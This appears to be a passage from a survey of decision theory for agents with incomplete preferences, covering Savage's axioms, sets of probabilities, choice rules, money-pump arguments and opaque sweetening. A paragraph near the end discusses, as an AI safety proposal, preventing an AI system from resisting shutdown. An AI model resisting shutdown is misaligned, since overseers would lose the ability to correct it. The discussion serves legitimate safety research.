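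A coherent agent accepts every gamble that might gain something and can't lose. She also accepts sums and positive multiples of gambles she accepts, and rejects a gamble that can't gain anything. The accepted gambles then form a convex cone, and Zaffalon and Miranda prove that these cones are equivalent to strict preferences that satisfy independence and have a worst act. Their result allows any number of states but only finitely many outcomes, and doesn't require a best outcome. With a weakened continuity axiom, they obtain sets of expected utilities in which some states may have probability zero. Without continuity, the cone can still describe a patient who won't accept any additional risk of death for a better life.

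Assuming a worst outcome has a drawback. If an agent's preferences don't include one, there is always a way to add it that commits her to as little as possible, but the extended preferences violate continuity unless she had no preferences to begin with. Any extension that satisfies continuity therefore adds more preferences than necessary.

In this framework, state independence for complete preferences is ordinary statistical independence between states and outcomes. The axioms that yield sets of probability/utility pairs correspond to *strong independence*, which builds the whole set from functions with this property. Zaffalon and Miranda point out that weaker notions of independence are available and arguably more intuitive. A weaker notion might allow the patient with equally probable types to leave "A for type 1" and "A for type 2" unranked, since her limits for A are the same in both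 cases. Leaving them unranked is reasonable if the value of A might depend on her type in some way she hasn't worked out. If A is described so fully that her type makes no difference to its value, her uncertainty about that value gives her no reason to treat the two differently, and the stronger notion seems right.

### Giving up transitivity as well

Bewley's agent needs every probability in her set to support a preference. In 2011 Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied the opposite rule, under which one supporting probability is enough. Their *justifiable preferences* are complete but not transitive. Under this rule, the patient with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6 finds $35 at least as good as the ticket on type 1, because the ticket is worth only $30 at the lowest probability. He also finds the ticket at least as good as $55, because it is worth $60 at the highest, but he does not find $35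 at least as good as $55.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study preferences that combine the two rules. They keep independence and a complete ranking of lotteries, so only beliefs cause incompleteness or intransitivity. Suppose the patient consults two doctors. One puts the probability of type 1 between 0.3 and 0.4, and the other puts it between 0.5 and 0.6. She can compare the ticket with a sure amount in two ways:

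- **First comparison.** The ticket is at least as good if some doctor finds it so under all of that doctor's probabilities.
- **Second comparison.** The ticket is at least as good if each doctor finds it so under at least one of that doctor's probabilities.

She applies the same tests to decide whether the sure amount is at least as good as the ticket. The results depend on how she combines the comparisons:

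| How she combines them | Ticket at least as good as | At least as good as the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | $50 or less | $40 or more |
| Both must agree | $40 or less | $50 or more |
| She averages the advantages | $45 or less | $45 or more |

If either comparison is enough, her preferences are complete, but $42 is at least as good as the ticket and the ticket is at least as good as $48. If both must agree, she avoids this conflict but can't compare the ticket with $42 or $48. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that, within their general class, the first rule characterises completeness. The second characterises a weak form of transitivity, which requires a constant act x to be at least as good as a constant act y whenever x is at least as good as some act that is at least as good as y. The third rule characterises the two properties together. It makes the ticket worth exactly $45,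 but with more than two types the patient's preferences among treatments can still be intransitive.

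## Savage's framework without completeness

The theorems about lotteries and Anscombe–Aumann acts take some probabilities as given, but Savage's framework does not, so the patient has no known chances against which to measure her beliefs or values. If we weaken P1 to require only that her preferences be a preorder, Savage's proof fails at several points.

### Where the proof fails

The patient still ranks some events through her preferences between bets, but if she can't compare a bet on E with a bet on F, she hasn't ranked E and F. No single probability measure then represents her ranking, because a measure orders every pair of events.

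Savage derives probabilities by dividing the possibilities into nearly equally probable cells, which requires the patient to compare the cells. An example adapted from *Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer 2012, published in 2014) shows how badly this method can fail. A pointer stops somewhere on a dial of length 1. The patient is sure that one half of the dial is three times as probable as the other, but any collection of intervals with total length 1/2 might be the favoured half. If we divide the dial into eight equal arcs, the probability of each ranges from 1/16 to 3/16, and she can't rank any two of them. Finer divisions don't help. Her measures assign different probabilities to every event except those that are null or practically certain.

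Without equally likely events, acts no longer induce lotteries. A treatment that gives H if the pointer stops in the left half and D otherwise has a chance of success anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Savage's swapping argument doesn't apply either, because it relies on exchanging outcomes between equally likely events.

The indifferences that calibrate utility disappear too. Suppose M has a utility of 0.8 for this patient, on the scale where D is 0 and H is 1. She prefers M to a bet on H if the winning part of the dial is at most 0.6 long, and prefers the bet if it is at least 0.87 long. In between she can't compare them, so no bet on the pointer is exactly as good as M. Her answers look like those of the earlier patient who was torn about the value of A. We can tell the two patients apart by asking about bets on two arcs of equal length, because a patient who is undecided only about values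 will be indifferent between those bets.

Dropping completeness also leaves a gap in the derivation of independence. Savage argues that a preference between two acts must also hold given that a fair coin lands heads, but his argument rules out only the opposite weak preference. Without completeness, the two acts may be incomparable given heads.

Suppose H and D are the only outcomes. A patient finds type 1 more likely than type 2, and thinks a coin toss splits each type into equally likely halves. She ranks one event at least as high as another in only two cases:

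- It contains at least as many halves of each type.
- It contains both halves of type 1 and the other contains neither.

This ranking is a preorder, and the resulting preferences satisfy P3, P4, P5 and the version of P2 in Savage's text. Yet she can't compare "type 1 and heads" with "type 2 and heads". Savage's proof often infers a preference from the absence of the opposite one, and without P1 each such inference needs its own axiom.

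### Which version of P2 to keep

The endpaper version of P2 is just completeness when applied to the certain event, so we would gain nothing by weakening P1 if we kept that version. An agent whose preferences have many gaps can still satisfy the version in the main text.

Liu compares the weak version in the text, which uses ≽, with a strict version that uses ≻. The two are equivalent for complete preferences. For a preorder, the weak version implies the strict one but not the reverse. Suppose H and M are the only outcomes, and a patient is indifferent between a treatment that gives H for both types and one that gives M for type 1 and H for type 2. She can't compare any other pair of treatments. If both treatments instead give M for type 2, she can no longer compare them, which violates the weak version. She satisfies the strict version trivially, because she has no strict preferences.

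Liu also distinguishes a weak and a strict form of the informal sure-thing principle, and mistakenly claims that a preorder can satisfy the weak form while violating the strict one. In his example, f₃ is better than f₄, and f₄ is exactly as good as f₁, yet f₃ and f₁ are incomparable, so the relation isn't transitive. Both forms follow from transitivity alone. For the strict form, if f is better than g given each type, whatever the acts share elsewhere, then changing f to g for one type and then the other makes it worse each time, so f is better than g by transitivity.

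Liu's second axiom is more problematic. It requires that an agent who can compare two acts can also compare them given any event. This is much stronger than P2, although Liu presents it as a consequence of P2. Suppose a patient has two probability measures over three types, (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), and prefers a treatment only when both measures support it. She prefers a bet on "type 1 or type 3" to a bet on type 2. Given that she doesn't have type 3, these become bets on types 1 and 2, which she can't rank. She satisfies P2 but violates Liu's axiom, even though her beliefs are typical of those he wants to model.

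Liu's main result needs only the text version of P2. He assumes that preferences are a preorder, that the agent can rank all the constant acts, and that P3, P4 and P5 hold. P4 must cover only strictly ranked prizes, as before. The ranking of events is then a *semi-qualitative probability*, Liu's term for a ranking with all the properties of a qualitative probability except completeness. As in his work with Gaifman, two constant acts are enough, so the result can apply to a patient who can't rank A and B. The patient with the coin has a semi-qualitative probability, so Liu's result doesn't guarantee that some set of measures reproduces the agent's comparisons. He leaves numerical probabilities to future work.

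The earlier derivation of P3 from the other axioms assumes that every pair of outcomes is ranked. Without completeness, it doesn't rule out a patient who can't compare A with B but prefers A given type 1, so we can no longer rely on it to show that P3 is redundant.

### Beliefs that depend on the prize

Liu keeps P4, so if someone can't compare two bets for one prize, she can't compare them for any other. Lehmann, in *Generalized Qualitative Probability*, rejects this. Suppose one event has a well-established probability and the other's is very uncertain. Lehmann thinks someone could reasonably prefer to bet on the first event when the prize is a million dollars but be undecided when it is one cent, even though she would like to have the cent.

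He therefore counts B as at least as plausible as A only if the agent weakly prefers the bet on B for *every* pair of prizes. He also takes preferences given an event as basic, instead of defining them through preferences among whole acts. His main postulates describe how preferences on two separate events combine. If g is at least as good as f given A, and the two are equally good given B, then g is at least as good as f given A or B. The converse holds unless A is negligible beside B, meaning that A makes no difference to any preference while B is still possible. P2 follows from these postulates.

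Unlike Savage's patient, Lehmann's can consider type 3 so improbable that it should never affect her choice while type 1 remains possible, yet still prefer H to D if she learned that she had type 3. For her, "type 1 or type 3" is no more plausible than type 1, but type 3 is more plausible than an impossible event. So we can't always remove a shared event from both sides of a comparison, as we could with Savage's ranking, though we can still safely add one. Lehmann's rules for ranking events allow for ordinary probabilities, infinitesimal ones, and an agent who considers only the most plausible state. He proves that every ranking that obeys these rules comes from some preferences that satisfy his postulates.

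Lehmann also conjectured that each such ranking contains exactly the comparisons on which all its complete extensions agree. The patient with the coin is a counterexample. If a complete extension made "type 2 and heads" more likely than "type 1 and heads", the same would hold for tails, and type 2 would be more likely than type 1. Every complete extension therefore ranks "type 1 and heads" at least as high as "type 2 and heads", but she leaves the pair unranked.

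He doesn't derive utilities, but one further postulate lets him treat acts more like lotteries. Suppose g is at least as good as f, and we make the same improvement to g on event B and to f on event A. If a bet on B with the same two outcomes is at least as good as a bet on A, the improved g must be at least as good as the improved f. It follows that two acts are equally good if they have the same finite set of outcomes and give each outcome on equally plausible events, which Savage proved using P6. But this result helps only if the patient finds enough events equally plausible, and the patient with the pointer finds no events equally plausible.

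### When a set of probabilities reproduces the ranking

The patient with the coin violates an axiom that Alon and Lehrer call *generalised finite cancellation*. It applies to a list of comparisons A₁ ⪰ B₁, A₂ ⪰ B₂ and so on. We count how often each state appears on the left and on the right, and cancel equal numbers. If this leaves k copies of an event E on the left and k copies of an event F on the right, the agent must find E at least as likely as F.

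The patient with the coin makes these three comparisons:

| Event | At least as likely as |
|---|---|
| Type 1 | Type 2 |
| Type 1 and heads | Type 1 and tails |
| Type 2 and tails | Type 2 and heads |

"Type 1 and tails" and "type 2 and tails" each appear once on both sides, so they cancel. This leaves two copies of "type 1 and heads" on the left and two of "type 2 and heads" on the right. Under the axiom, she must find "type 1 and heads" at least as likely as "type 2 and heads".

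Scott's condition is enough for a complete ranking because it makes the opposite strict comparison inconsistent. If the ranking is incomplete, the axiom must also require some of the missing comparisons. The patient with five subtypes made four comparisons that fitted no probability measure, but the first three alone are consistent. Cancelling the subtypes that appear on both sides of those three leaves {1, 3, 4} on the left and {2, 5} on the right, so she can't leave that pair unranked.

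One could object, as Nau did to Seidenfeld's indirect reasoning, that ruling out one preference doesn't establish the opposite one. Like Scott's condition, the axiom is most convincing when the prizes are small sums of money. With such prizes, the patient with the coin would accept two identical exchanges of tickets as a package, and it would be odd for the patient to have no view about one exchange alone.

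For finitely many states, Alon and Lehrer need only three conditions besides cancellation: every event is at least as likely as itself, every event is at least as likely as the impossible event, and the impossible event isn't at least as likely as the certain one. These four conditions hold if and only if there is a set of probability measures such that A ⪰ B exactly when A is at least as probable as B under every measure in the set. Transitivity follows from cancellation, since cancelling B from A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C leaves A ⪰ C.

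The proof can use the same geometry as the one for sets of utilities. We write each comparison as a list of numbers, with 1 for a state only in the first event, −1 for a state only in the second and 0 for the rest. The lists for the agent's comparisons generate a cone. By cancellation, the agent already makes every comparison whose list lies in the cone. For any other comparison, a flat surface separates its list from the cone, and that surface corresponds to a probability measure under which that comparison fails but all of the agent's hold.

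This improves on Savage in one respect, because it covers a patient with only two types and no coin. But the measures may not be very informative. If she judges only that type 1 is more likely than type 2, every probability for type 1 from 0.5 to 1 is consistent with her judgement.

### Restating P6

With infinitely many states, the agent's comparisons may have to satisfy a richness condition, as Savage's did. His P6 requires a strict preference to survive sufficiently small changes, which doesn't suit a set of measures. Suppose a patient's probabilities for type 1 range from 0.5 to 0.6. She finds type 1 more likely than heads on a fair coin, because all her measures make it at least as probable and some make it more probable. But if we add even a very improbable non-null event to heads, the measure that gives type 1 a probability of 0.5 now makes type 1 the less probable of the two. She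 can then no longer compare them, which violates P6.

Alon and Lehrer's condition instead applies when a weak comparison fails to hold. If A isn't at least as likely as B, it must be possible to divide the states outside A into finitely many events such that adding any one of them to A still doesn't make it at least as likely as B. All the measures must give each of these events a probability above some fixed positive number. For complete rankings, this condition amounts to P6 applied to bets, since A then fails to be at least as likely as B exactly when B is more likely.

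With this condition, a set of measures again reproduces the ranking, and all of them agree about which events are null. This excludes the agent from earlier in Ellsberg's problem whose probability for a black ball ranged from 0 to 2/3, even if we add coin tosses to make the number of states infinite. A range from 0.01 to 0.66 would be acceptable.

Savage's uniqueness result fails without completeness. Different sets of probability measures can represent the same ranking of events, even when each set includes all averages and limits of its members. The agent compares only whole events, never half of one event with a third of another, so her comparisons may not fully determine the set. Alon and Lehrer suggest using the largest set, which contains every measure that respects all her comparisons. Agent A then makes every comparison that agent B makes exactly when A's largest set is contained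 in B's.

In *Decision-Making in the Context of Imprecise Probabilistic Beliefs*, Klaus Nehring obtains a unique set of probability measures by assuming that every event divides into two equally likely parts. Alon and Lehrer object that this assumption is strong, because it forces all the measures to agree about many events, and that it fails when there are finitely many states. A patient who believes a coin is fair and unrelated to her disease can easily satisfy it, since heads and tails divide each type of the disease into equally likely halves. But the coin then serves much the same purpose as the known chances that Savage wanted to avoid.

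### Probabilities and utilities together

A ranking of events covers only beliefs. Borie's *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom* (2023) extends Savage's framework to agents who are undecided about both beliefs and values. It axiomatises preferences represented by a set of probabilities and a set of utilities, without taking any probabilities as given. It places few restrictions on the outcomes, whereas Nau's theorem, for example, requires a finite number of them.

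To see why Savage's axioms need revision here, we can check which of them hold for an agent who weakly prefers f to g exactly when every probability/utility pair in some set gives f at least as high an expected utility:

| Axiom | Does it hold for a set of pairs? |
|---|---|
| P1 | Only as a preorder |
| P2 | Yes, in the text version |
| P3 | Yes, if all the measures agree about which events are null |
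| P4 | Yes, for prizes that every utility function ranks strictly the same way |
| P5 | Yes, if there are two such prizes |
| P6 | Not in general, because a strict preference may be a tie for some pairs |
| P7 | Yes, if the utilities are bounded |

The restriction on P4 is easy to overlook. Suppose a patient is torn between two views. On the first, type 1 has a probability of 0.4, and the extra year in A+ is worth nothing. On the second, type 1 has a probability of 0.6, and the extra year has some value. She can't compare a bet on type 1 with a bet on type 2 if the prizes are H and D. If the prizes are A+ and A, the bets are equally good on the first view and the bet on type 1 is better on the second, so she prefers the bet on type 1. Her preferences therefore violate P4, although her beliefs are the same in both cases. Bets with prizes H and D reveal her beliefs better because H is better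 than D on both views.

Borie's approach also covers two special cases. One has a single utility function and a set of probability measures, as in Bewley's model, and the other has a single probability measure and a set of utility functions.

The second case is closer to Savage's original proof, because a complete ranking of events can again give exact probabilities. One difficulty is that Savage's swapping argument covers only outcomes that the agent ranks. We can get round this with a third outcome. Suppose a patient can't compare A with B but prefers both to D, and take three equally likely events:

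| Step | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | D |
| Swap A and D | D | B | A |
| Swap B and D | B | D | A |
| Swap A and D | B | A | D |

Each swap exchanges two outcomes that she ranks, so by P2 and P4 it makes the act neither better nor worse. Together, the three swaps exchange A and B on the first two events. She is therefore indifferent between acts that induce the same lottery, even if she can't rank some of their outcomes. Independence still doesn't follow from P2, for the reason the coin example showed. We need a further axiom to ensure that mixing preserves preferences between lotteries.

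Acts with infinitely many outcomes raise another difficulty. Savage's agent ranks such an act between two simple acts made up of slightly better and slightly worse bets on H. For the earlier patient with two utility functions, the closest bet above A gives an 80% chance of H, and the closest bet below it gives a 60% chance. Using finer bands doesn't narrow this gap, so P7 no longer fixes the act's place in her ranking through bets on H alone. To extend the representation to such acts, we would need either simple acts that are close to them under every utility function at once or a stronger axiom than P7.

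## How to choose when preferences are incomplete

A set of utility functions determines which options a patient prefers, but not which one she should choose when she can't rank the best of them. The patient with two utility functions, one favouring a longer life and the other a better one, values A at 0.8 and 0.6, B at 0.6 and 0.8, and M at 0.65 on both. If she has to pick one of the three, her preferences don't exclude any of them, so she needs a further rule.

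### Four rules

*Maximality* permits any maximal option, that is, any to which she prefers no alternative. She may therefore pick A, B or M.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, in 1974. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one member of the set. Levi had in mind sets of probabilities that include all averages of their members. Here, A is best under the first utility function and B under the second. M isn't best under either function or any average of the two. However she weights the functions, the values of A and B add up to 1.4, so at least one of them is worth 0.7 or more.

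M is maximal because the second function ranks it above A and the first ranks it above B. To be E-admissible, M would have to rank above both under a single function. A defender of Levi's rule can object that no consistent way of weighing length against quality supports a patient's choice of M. But Levi's rule has an odd consequence too, since it lets her pick M when the only alternative is A, and when the only alternative is B, but not when both are available, although she prefers neither of them to M. If she can toss a coin to decide between A and B, both rules exclude M, because she prefers an even chance of A or B to M.

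Levi's requirement about averages affects which options are E-admissible, even though adding averages never changes her preferences. A treatment worth 0.75 on both functions is best under their average but not under either function alone, so without averages, E-admissibility would rule out what looks like an excellent compromise.

Truman Bewley added a rule of *inertia* to his model of incomplete beliefs. The agent keeps what she has, or follows her existing plan, unless she strictly prefers an alternative. If the patient already receives standard care, she stays with M when a doctor offers her A or B. The earlier patient whose probability for type 1 ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 buys a ticket that pays $100 for type 1 only if it costs less than $30, and sells one only for more than $60. Inertia could explain why people often trade less than we would expect. However, the rule doesn't help a newly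 diagnosed patient who has no treatment yet, and under it two patients with the same preferences and options can choose differently because they had different starting points.

Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler (2010) instead use caution to complete the preferences. They give the agent two rankings. One is incomplete and contains only the preferences she could justify to others, and the other is complete and guides her choices. The second must include every preference in the first. It must also favour a constant act over an uncertain one whenever the first doesn't rank the uncertain act at least as high. If the first ranking follows Bewley's model, these conditions imply that the second follows maxmin expected utility with the same set of probabilities. The ticket on type 1 is then worth exactly $30 to the patient. But preferences completed this way can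 violate P2, which Bewley's agent satisfies. For example, a cautious agent whose probability for a black ball ranges from 0 to 2/3 makes the Ellsberg choices.

Caution works less well for incomplete values. If we judge each outcome by the lower of its values on the patient's two utility functions, A and B score 0.6 and M scores 0.65, so she should choose M. If we multiply the second function by ten, her preferences stay the same, but the lower value always comes from the first function, so she should choose A. To apply the rule, we need a common scale for the two functions, such as setting D at 0 and H at 1 on both, and her preferences don't determine which scale to use. The problem doesn't arise in Gilboa and his colleagues' theory, because their agent has only one utility function.

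### Trading down from A+ to A

Suppose the patient is about to start a treatment that will give her A+. Her clinic offers to switch her to a treatment that gives B. If she accepts, it will offer to switch her from B to A. Maximality permits both switches, because she can't rank B against either A+ or A. If she makes both, she ends up with A, although she prefers A+ and could have kept it.

This is a *money pump*. In the usual version, the agent pays a little money and gets back what she started with. A patient who was indifferent between A+ and B would avoid this one, because she would strictly prefer B to A and refuse the second switch.

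Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considers this pump inconclusive as it stands because it allows the loss without forcing it. The patient might stop at B, which she doesn't consider worse than A+. He also requires that she know all the offers in advance, because a loss to someone with more information needn't reveal anything wrong with her preferences.

Foresight alone doesn't protect her from ending up with A. Looking ahead, she sees she could end up with A+, B or A, and she rules out A because A+ is better. She can still plan to switch to B and stop there. But once she has B, A+ is no longer available, and if she applies maximality to the remaining options, she may take A.

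Inertia protects her, since she never gives up A+ for B, but it can make her miss a gain. In a comment on *Why not subagents*, an essay on agents with incomplete preferences, Elliott Thornley considers a similar rule, which permits a trade only for something strictly better. Suppose the patient starts with A and can switch to B, and then from B to A+. If she judges each offer separately, she refuses the first and keeps A when she could have had A+.

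### Gustafsson's argument that incompleteness is irrational

Gustafsson makes the pump stricter in two stages. The first shows that the patient should refuse to switch from A+ to B if she will later be able to switch to A. He relies on four principles:

- It is irrational knowingly to pay for what one could have kept for free.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
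- Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that she can still reach. Gustafsson calls this *decision-tree separability*.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what she will in fact choose later.

By the first two principles, if her preferences are rational and she makes both switches, one of the switches must be irrational. It can't be the second, because A+ is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B to A. So the first is irrational and, by the last principle, would be even if she went on to keep B.

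A patient who takes this precaution avoids the simple pump, but Gustafsson then uses the precaution against her. Let A− be A with one year less, and B− be B with one year less, and suppose both losses are too small for her to rank the shortened lives against the other kind of life. She starts with A+ and receives up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the sequence:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
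|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A− | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | She keeps A+ |

We work backwards from offer 4, where she can't rank B− and A+ and so might take either. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B, so she would accept B as a precaution. At offer 2, she would then be choosing between A− and B, which she can't rank, so she might take A−. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks A−, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything she prefers to A. So she accepts A at once and loses a year, although she could have kept A+ by refusing every offer.

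This time her preferences and the precaution force the loss. Gustafsson also shows that she needs to trust her later choices only at points she can reach without making a mistake, which avoids a common objection to working backwards. The argument doesn't require any clinic to make such offers in real life. Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in all situations, since being rational shouldn't depend on luck.

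### Remembering what one passed up

One way to resist is to reject separability, as the *resolute* agents from the dispute over P2 do by carrying out their plans. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to follow a plan if one now prefers to abandon it. That may be a good objection to a resolute agent with cyclic preferences, but it doesn't apply here, because the patient who planned to stop at B doesn't prefer A when the clinic offers it. Gustafsson also argues that if she revises her preferences to fit the plan, she concedes that the original ones were defective. But she needn't revise them, since she can keep B without ranking it above A.

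*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) suggests a policy that doesn't require the agent to plan: she never chooses an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, for example, she refuses A. The policy also protects her from the pump with four offers. By offer 4 she has turned down B, so she refuses B− and keeps A+. At offer 2 she has turned down A, so she refuses A−. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to B or A+, and she has no reason to accept A.

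Thornley argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences if she knows the offers in advance, can work backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she has turned down x and must now choose between y and z. The policy forbids y because she prefers x to y. It would force her to act against her preferences only if she also preferred y to z. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer x to z, so with foresight she would have taken x. Without foresight, the policy can fail. For example, if the clinic unexpectedly withdraws B after she has given up A+, she may have to choose between A and A−. The policy forbids both because they are worse than A+, so she has to make an exception.

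*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops this idea into a general rule, *dynamic strong maximality*. At each point the agent considers the plans that her preferences currently allow, and picks one that wasn't worse than any of the others at any earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent who reconsiders her plans at every step and follows this rule never ends up with a result worse than another she could have had. The proof also covers uncertain events, if their probabilities don't depend on what she plans to do afterwards. If she works backwards from the final choices, a version of the rule protects her even without that restriction. A similar rule that ignores earlier points doesn't protect her. Her preferences needn't be transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

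Gustafsson would answer that both rules violate separability, because whether the patient once had A+ should not affect how she compares B with A. He accepts that his argument would fail if a past choice could make it irrational to take A.

Separability is plausible when the patient's preferences settle the choice between the remaining options. When they don't, she has to decide in some other way, and it is hard to see why she may toss a coin but not consider what she gave up. Gustafsson's conclusion about the first switch is also difficult to accept. He would let her exchange A+ for B if B were the only offer, but he considers the exchange irrational if another offer follows, even when she is certain that she will refuse it and keep B. His argument shows that incomplete preferences combined with separability can lead to a loss, but the patient can reasonably give up separability instead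 of completing her preferences.

If his argument fails, so does much of his wider case for expected utility, because his money-pump arguments for transitivity, the standard independence axiom and continuity assume completeness. His arguments against cycles and for a weaker form of independence do not need that assumption.

### Whether the rule completes her preferences

If a patient has given up A+ for B, she refuses A, so someone who sees only her refusal might conclude that she prefers B. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objects that Petersen's rule merely completes her preferences at the start, because she picks a plan and then acts as though she had a complete ranking.

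Petersen replies, much as Sen did about Buridan's ass, that what an agent happens to choose doesn't show what her preferences permit. Once a mule that can't rank hay and water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but its preferences also permitted it to set off towards the water.

We can test the objection by considering several decisions. If the patient has not already turned down a better option, she may choose either option from A and B, or from A+ and B, but she always chooses A+ over A. No complete ranking permits exactly these choices, for the same reason that no one-way function identified the maximal options in every menu. For any single sequence like the clinic's, however, some complete ranking fits the outcome.

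She may not act like an expected-utility maximiser even in a single choice. Under Petersen's rule she can pick M from A, B and M, although no expected-utility function consistent with her preferences ranks M highest.

Some completion can still occur if new options appear that she hadn't thought of. Petersen proves that none occurs without new options, and that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much can occur. So if preferences are judgements about which options are better, the rule leaves hers incomplete. If they are only a record of what she chose, the record may look complete, but the rule didn't determine the ranking in advance.

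This question has also mattered in AI safety, where many writers argued that sufficiently capable agents will come to maximise a utility function, since otherwise they would pursue strategies that leave them worse off than an available alternative. Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and replies that no theorem supports it. Savage's theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's assume completeness and aren't about such losses. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes both completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments need further premises, such as separability, that a capable agent might not satisfy. Petersen's results support Thornley's proposal to use gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025)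 also consider human preferences. They argue that people who must choose between answers they can't compare may reverse their choices and appear irrational to a system learning what they want, so such a system should allow for incomparability.

### Opaque sweetening

Incomplete preferences cause further trouble when the patient doesn't know what each option will give her. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a problem now known as *opaque sweetening*. To adapt it, let B+ be B with one more year of life, worth 0.62 and 0.82 on the patient's two functions, and suppose the two types of her disease are equally probable:

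| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

If she has type 1, the sweetened treatment gives B+ instead of A, and she can't rank these. If she has type 2, it gives A+ instead of B, and she can't rank these either. So she knows that learning her type would leave her with no preference between the treatments, whichever type she has. This suggests she should have no preference now.

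However, the sweetened treatment offers an even chance of A+ or B+, and the plain one offers an even chance of A or B. The sweetened treatment's expected utility is 0.72 under both functions, compared with 0.7 for the plain one. We can reach the same conclusion without utilities. Since the types are equally probable, the plain treatment should be exactly as good as one that gives B for type 1 and A for type 2. The sweetened treatment is better than this alternative for both types.

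Lederman calls the principle behind the first argument *Statewise Negative Dominance*. Under it, one act is strictly preferred to another only if its outcome is strictly preferred in at least one state. This principle conflicts with *stochastic dominance*, which requires the patient to prefer a lottery that improves her chances of getting good outcomes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses this requirement for agents who can't rank every outcome.

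Stochastic dominance must be defined carefully for such agents. On the usual definition, one lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance. Suppose one lottery gives a 70% chance of H and a 30% chance of D, and a second gives equal chances of A, B and H. The first gives a 70% chance of something at least as good as A, while the second gives a two-thirds chance, and the same is true for B. The first also does at least as well for each of the patient's other original outcomes, so it dominates the second. But its expected utility is only 0.7 on both of her utility functions, compared with 0.8 for the second, and it could kill her.

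Lederman credits the philosopher Jeffrey Russell with noticing the problem and uses a better definition of dominance. We divide the two lotteries into matching pieces of equal probability. The first lottery dominates if its outcome is at least as good in every pair of pieces and better in at least one. The sweetened treatment passes this test because we can match A+ with A and B+ with B. The lottery between H and D fails it.

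The case for sweetening seems stronger. For complete preferences, Statewise Negative Dominance follows from ordinary dominance, because if one outcome isn't better than another, the other is at least as good. That inference fails if the patient can't compare the outcomes. After learning her type, she would be undecided and wouldn't consider the plain treatment at least as good. Her indecision gives her no reason to ignore the better chances she has now.

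### Negative Dominance

Lederman proposes a weaker principle, *Negative Dominance*. If an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, she must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Preferring the sweetened treatment satisfies this principle, since A+ is better than A. But the patient's preference for an even chance of A or B over M violates it, because she prefers neither A nor B to M.

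Lederman's main argument for the principle is that a person who chooses a lottery gets only one of its outcomes. If the patient gives up M for the even chance, she will end up with A or B, and she doesn't consider either better than M, so it is unclear why she should prefer the lottery.

He proves that the conflict goes well beyond this example. Suppose a patient compares changes to her life, where (4, −2) means four more years of life and a loss of two points on a scale of quality. More of either is better, but she can't compare gains in one with losses in the other. She is also neutral towards fair gambles that affect only one of the two, so an even chance of gaining or losing four years is as good as no change. All the outcomes in each lottery below are equally likely:

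| Step | Lottery | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | Equally good |
| 2 | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | Better |
| 3 | (−2, 4), (4, −2) | Better |

Step 1 mixes a fair gamble on years with a fair gamble on quality, and by independence the mixture is as good as no change. Step 2 improves two of the outcomes by replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Step 3 combines outcomes that differ in only one respect. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is as good as (−2, 4), and an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2). By independence and transitivity, she prefers the resulting lottery, an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), to no change. But she prefers neither of these outcomes to no change, which violates Negative Dominance.

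The proof doesn't require her to be exactly neutral towards fair gambles. Lederman derives a similar conflict for patients who value each extra year less than the one before, and for patients who accept some trade-offs between length and quality.

One way to keep both independence and Negative Dominance is to have fewer preferences. If the patient with two utility functions added a third, on which A and B were both worth 0.6 and M was worth 0.65, she couldn't compare the even chance with M. Lederman shows that a large enough set of utility functions can satisfy both principles, but then the patient can no longer treat all fair gambles on years, or all fair gambles on quality, as neutral. He thinks a rational person could be neutral in this way, so he prefers to restrict independence to cases where all the outcomes involved can be compared with one another. He proves that this weaker principle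 is consistent with both stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance.

Lederman acknowledges that his theory has drawbacks. He hasn't found a simple formula that represents the resulting preferences. The theory also implies that the lottery in step 1 isn't as good as no change, even though it is an even mixture of two gambles that are each as good as no change. People who make the Allais choices can say that changing a shared outcome removed a guarantee. That explanation doesn't work here because both gambles were already risky, so Lederman concludes that these failures of independence need a new justification.

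Which principle the patient should give up seems to depend on why she can't rank A, B and M. If she is torn between two definite views about the value of length and quality, the even chance is better than M on both views. On each view, one result is 0.15 better than M and the other is only 0.05 worse, so she can see that the gamble is favourable even though she doesn't know which result would be the good one. To follow Lederman's Negative Dominance, she would have to ignore something on which both views agree. If she has no such views and finds the outcomes too different to compare, she has less reason to trust the averages, and Negative Dominance is more attractive.

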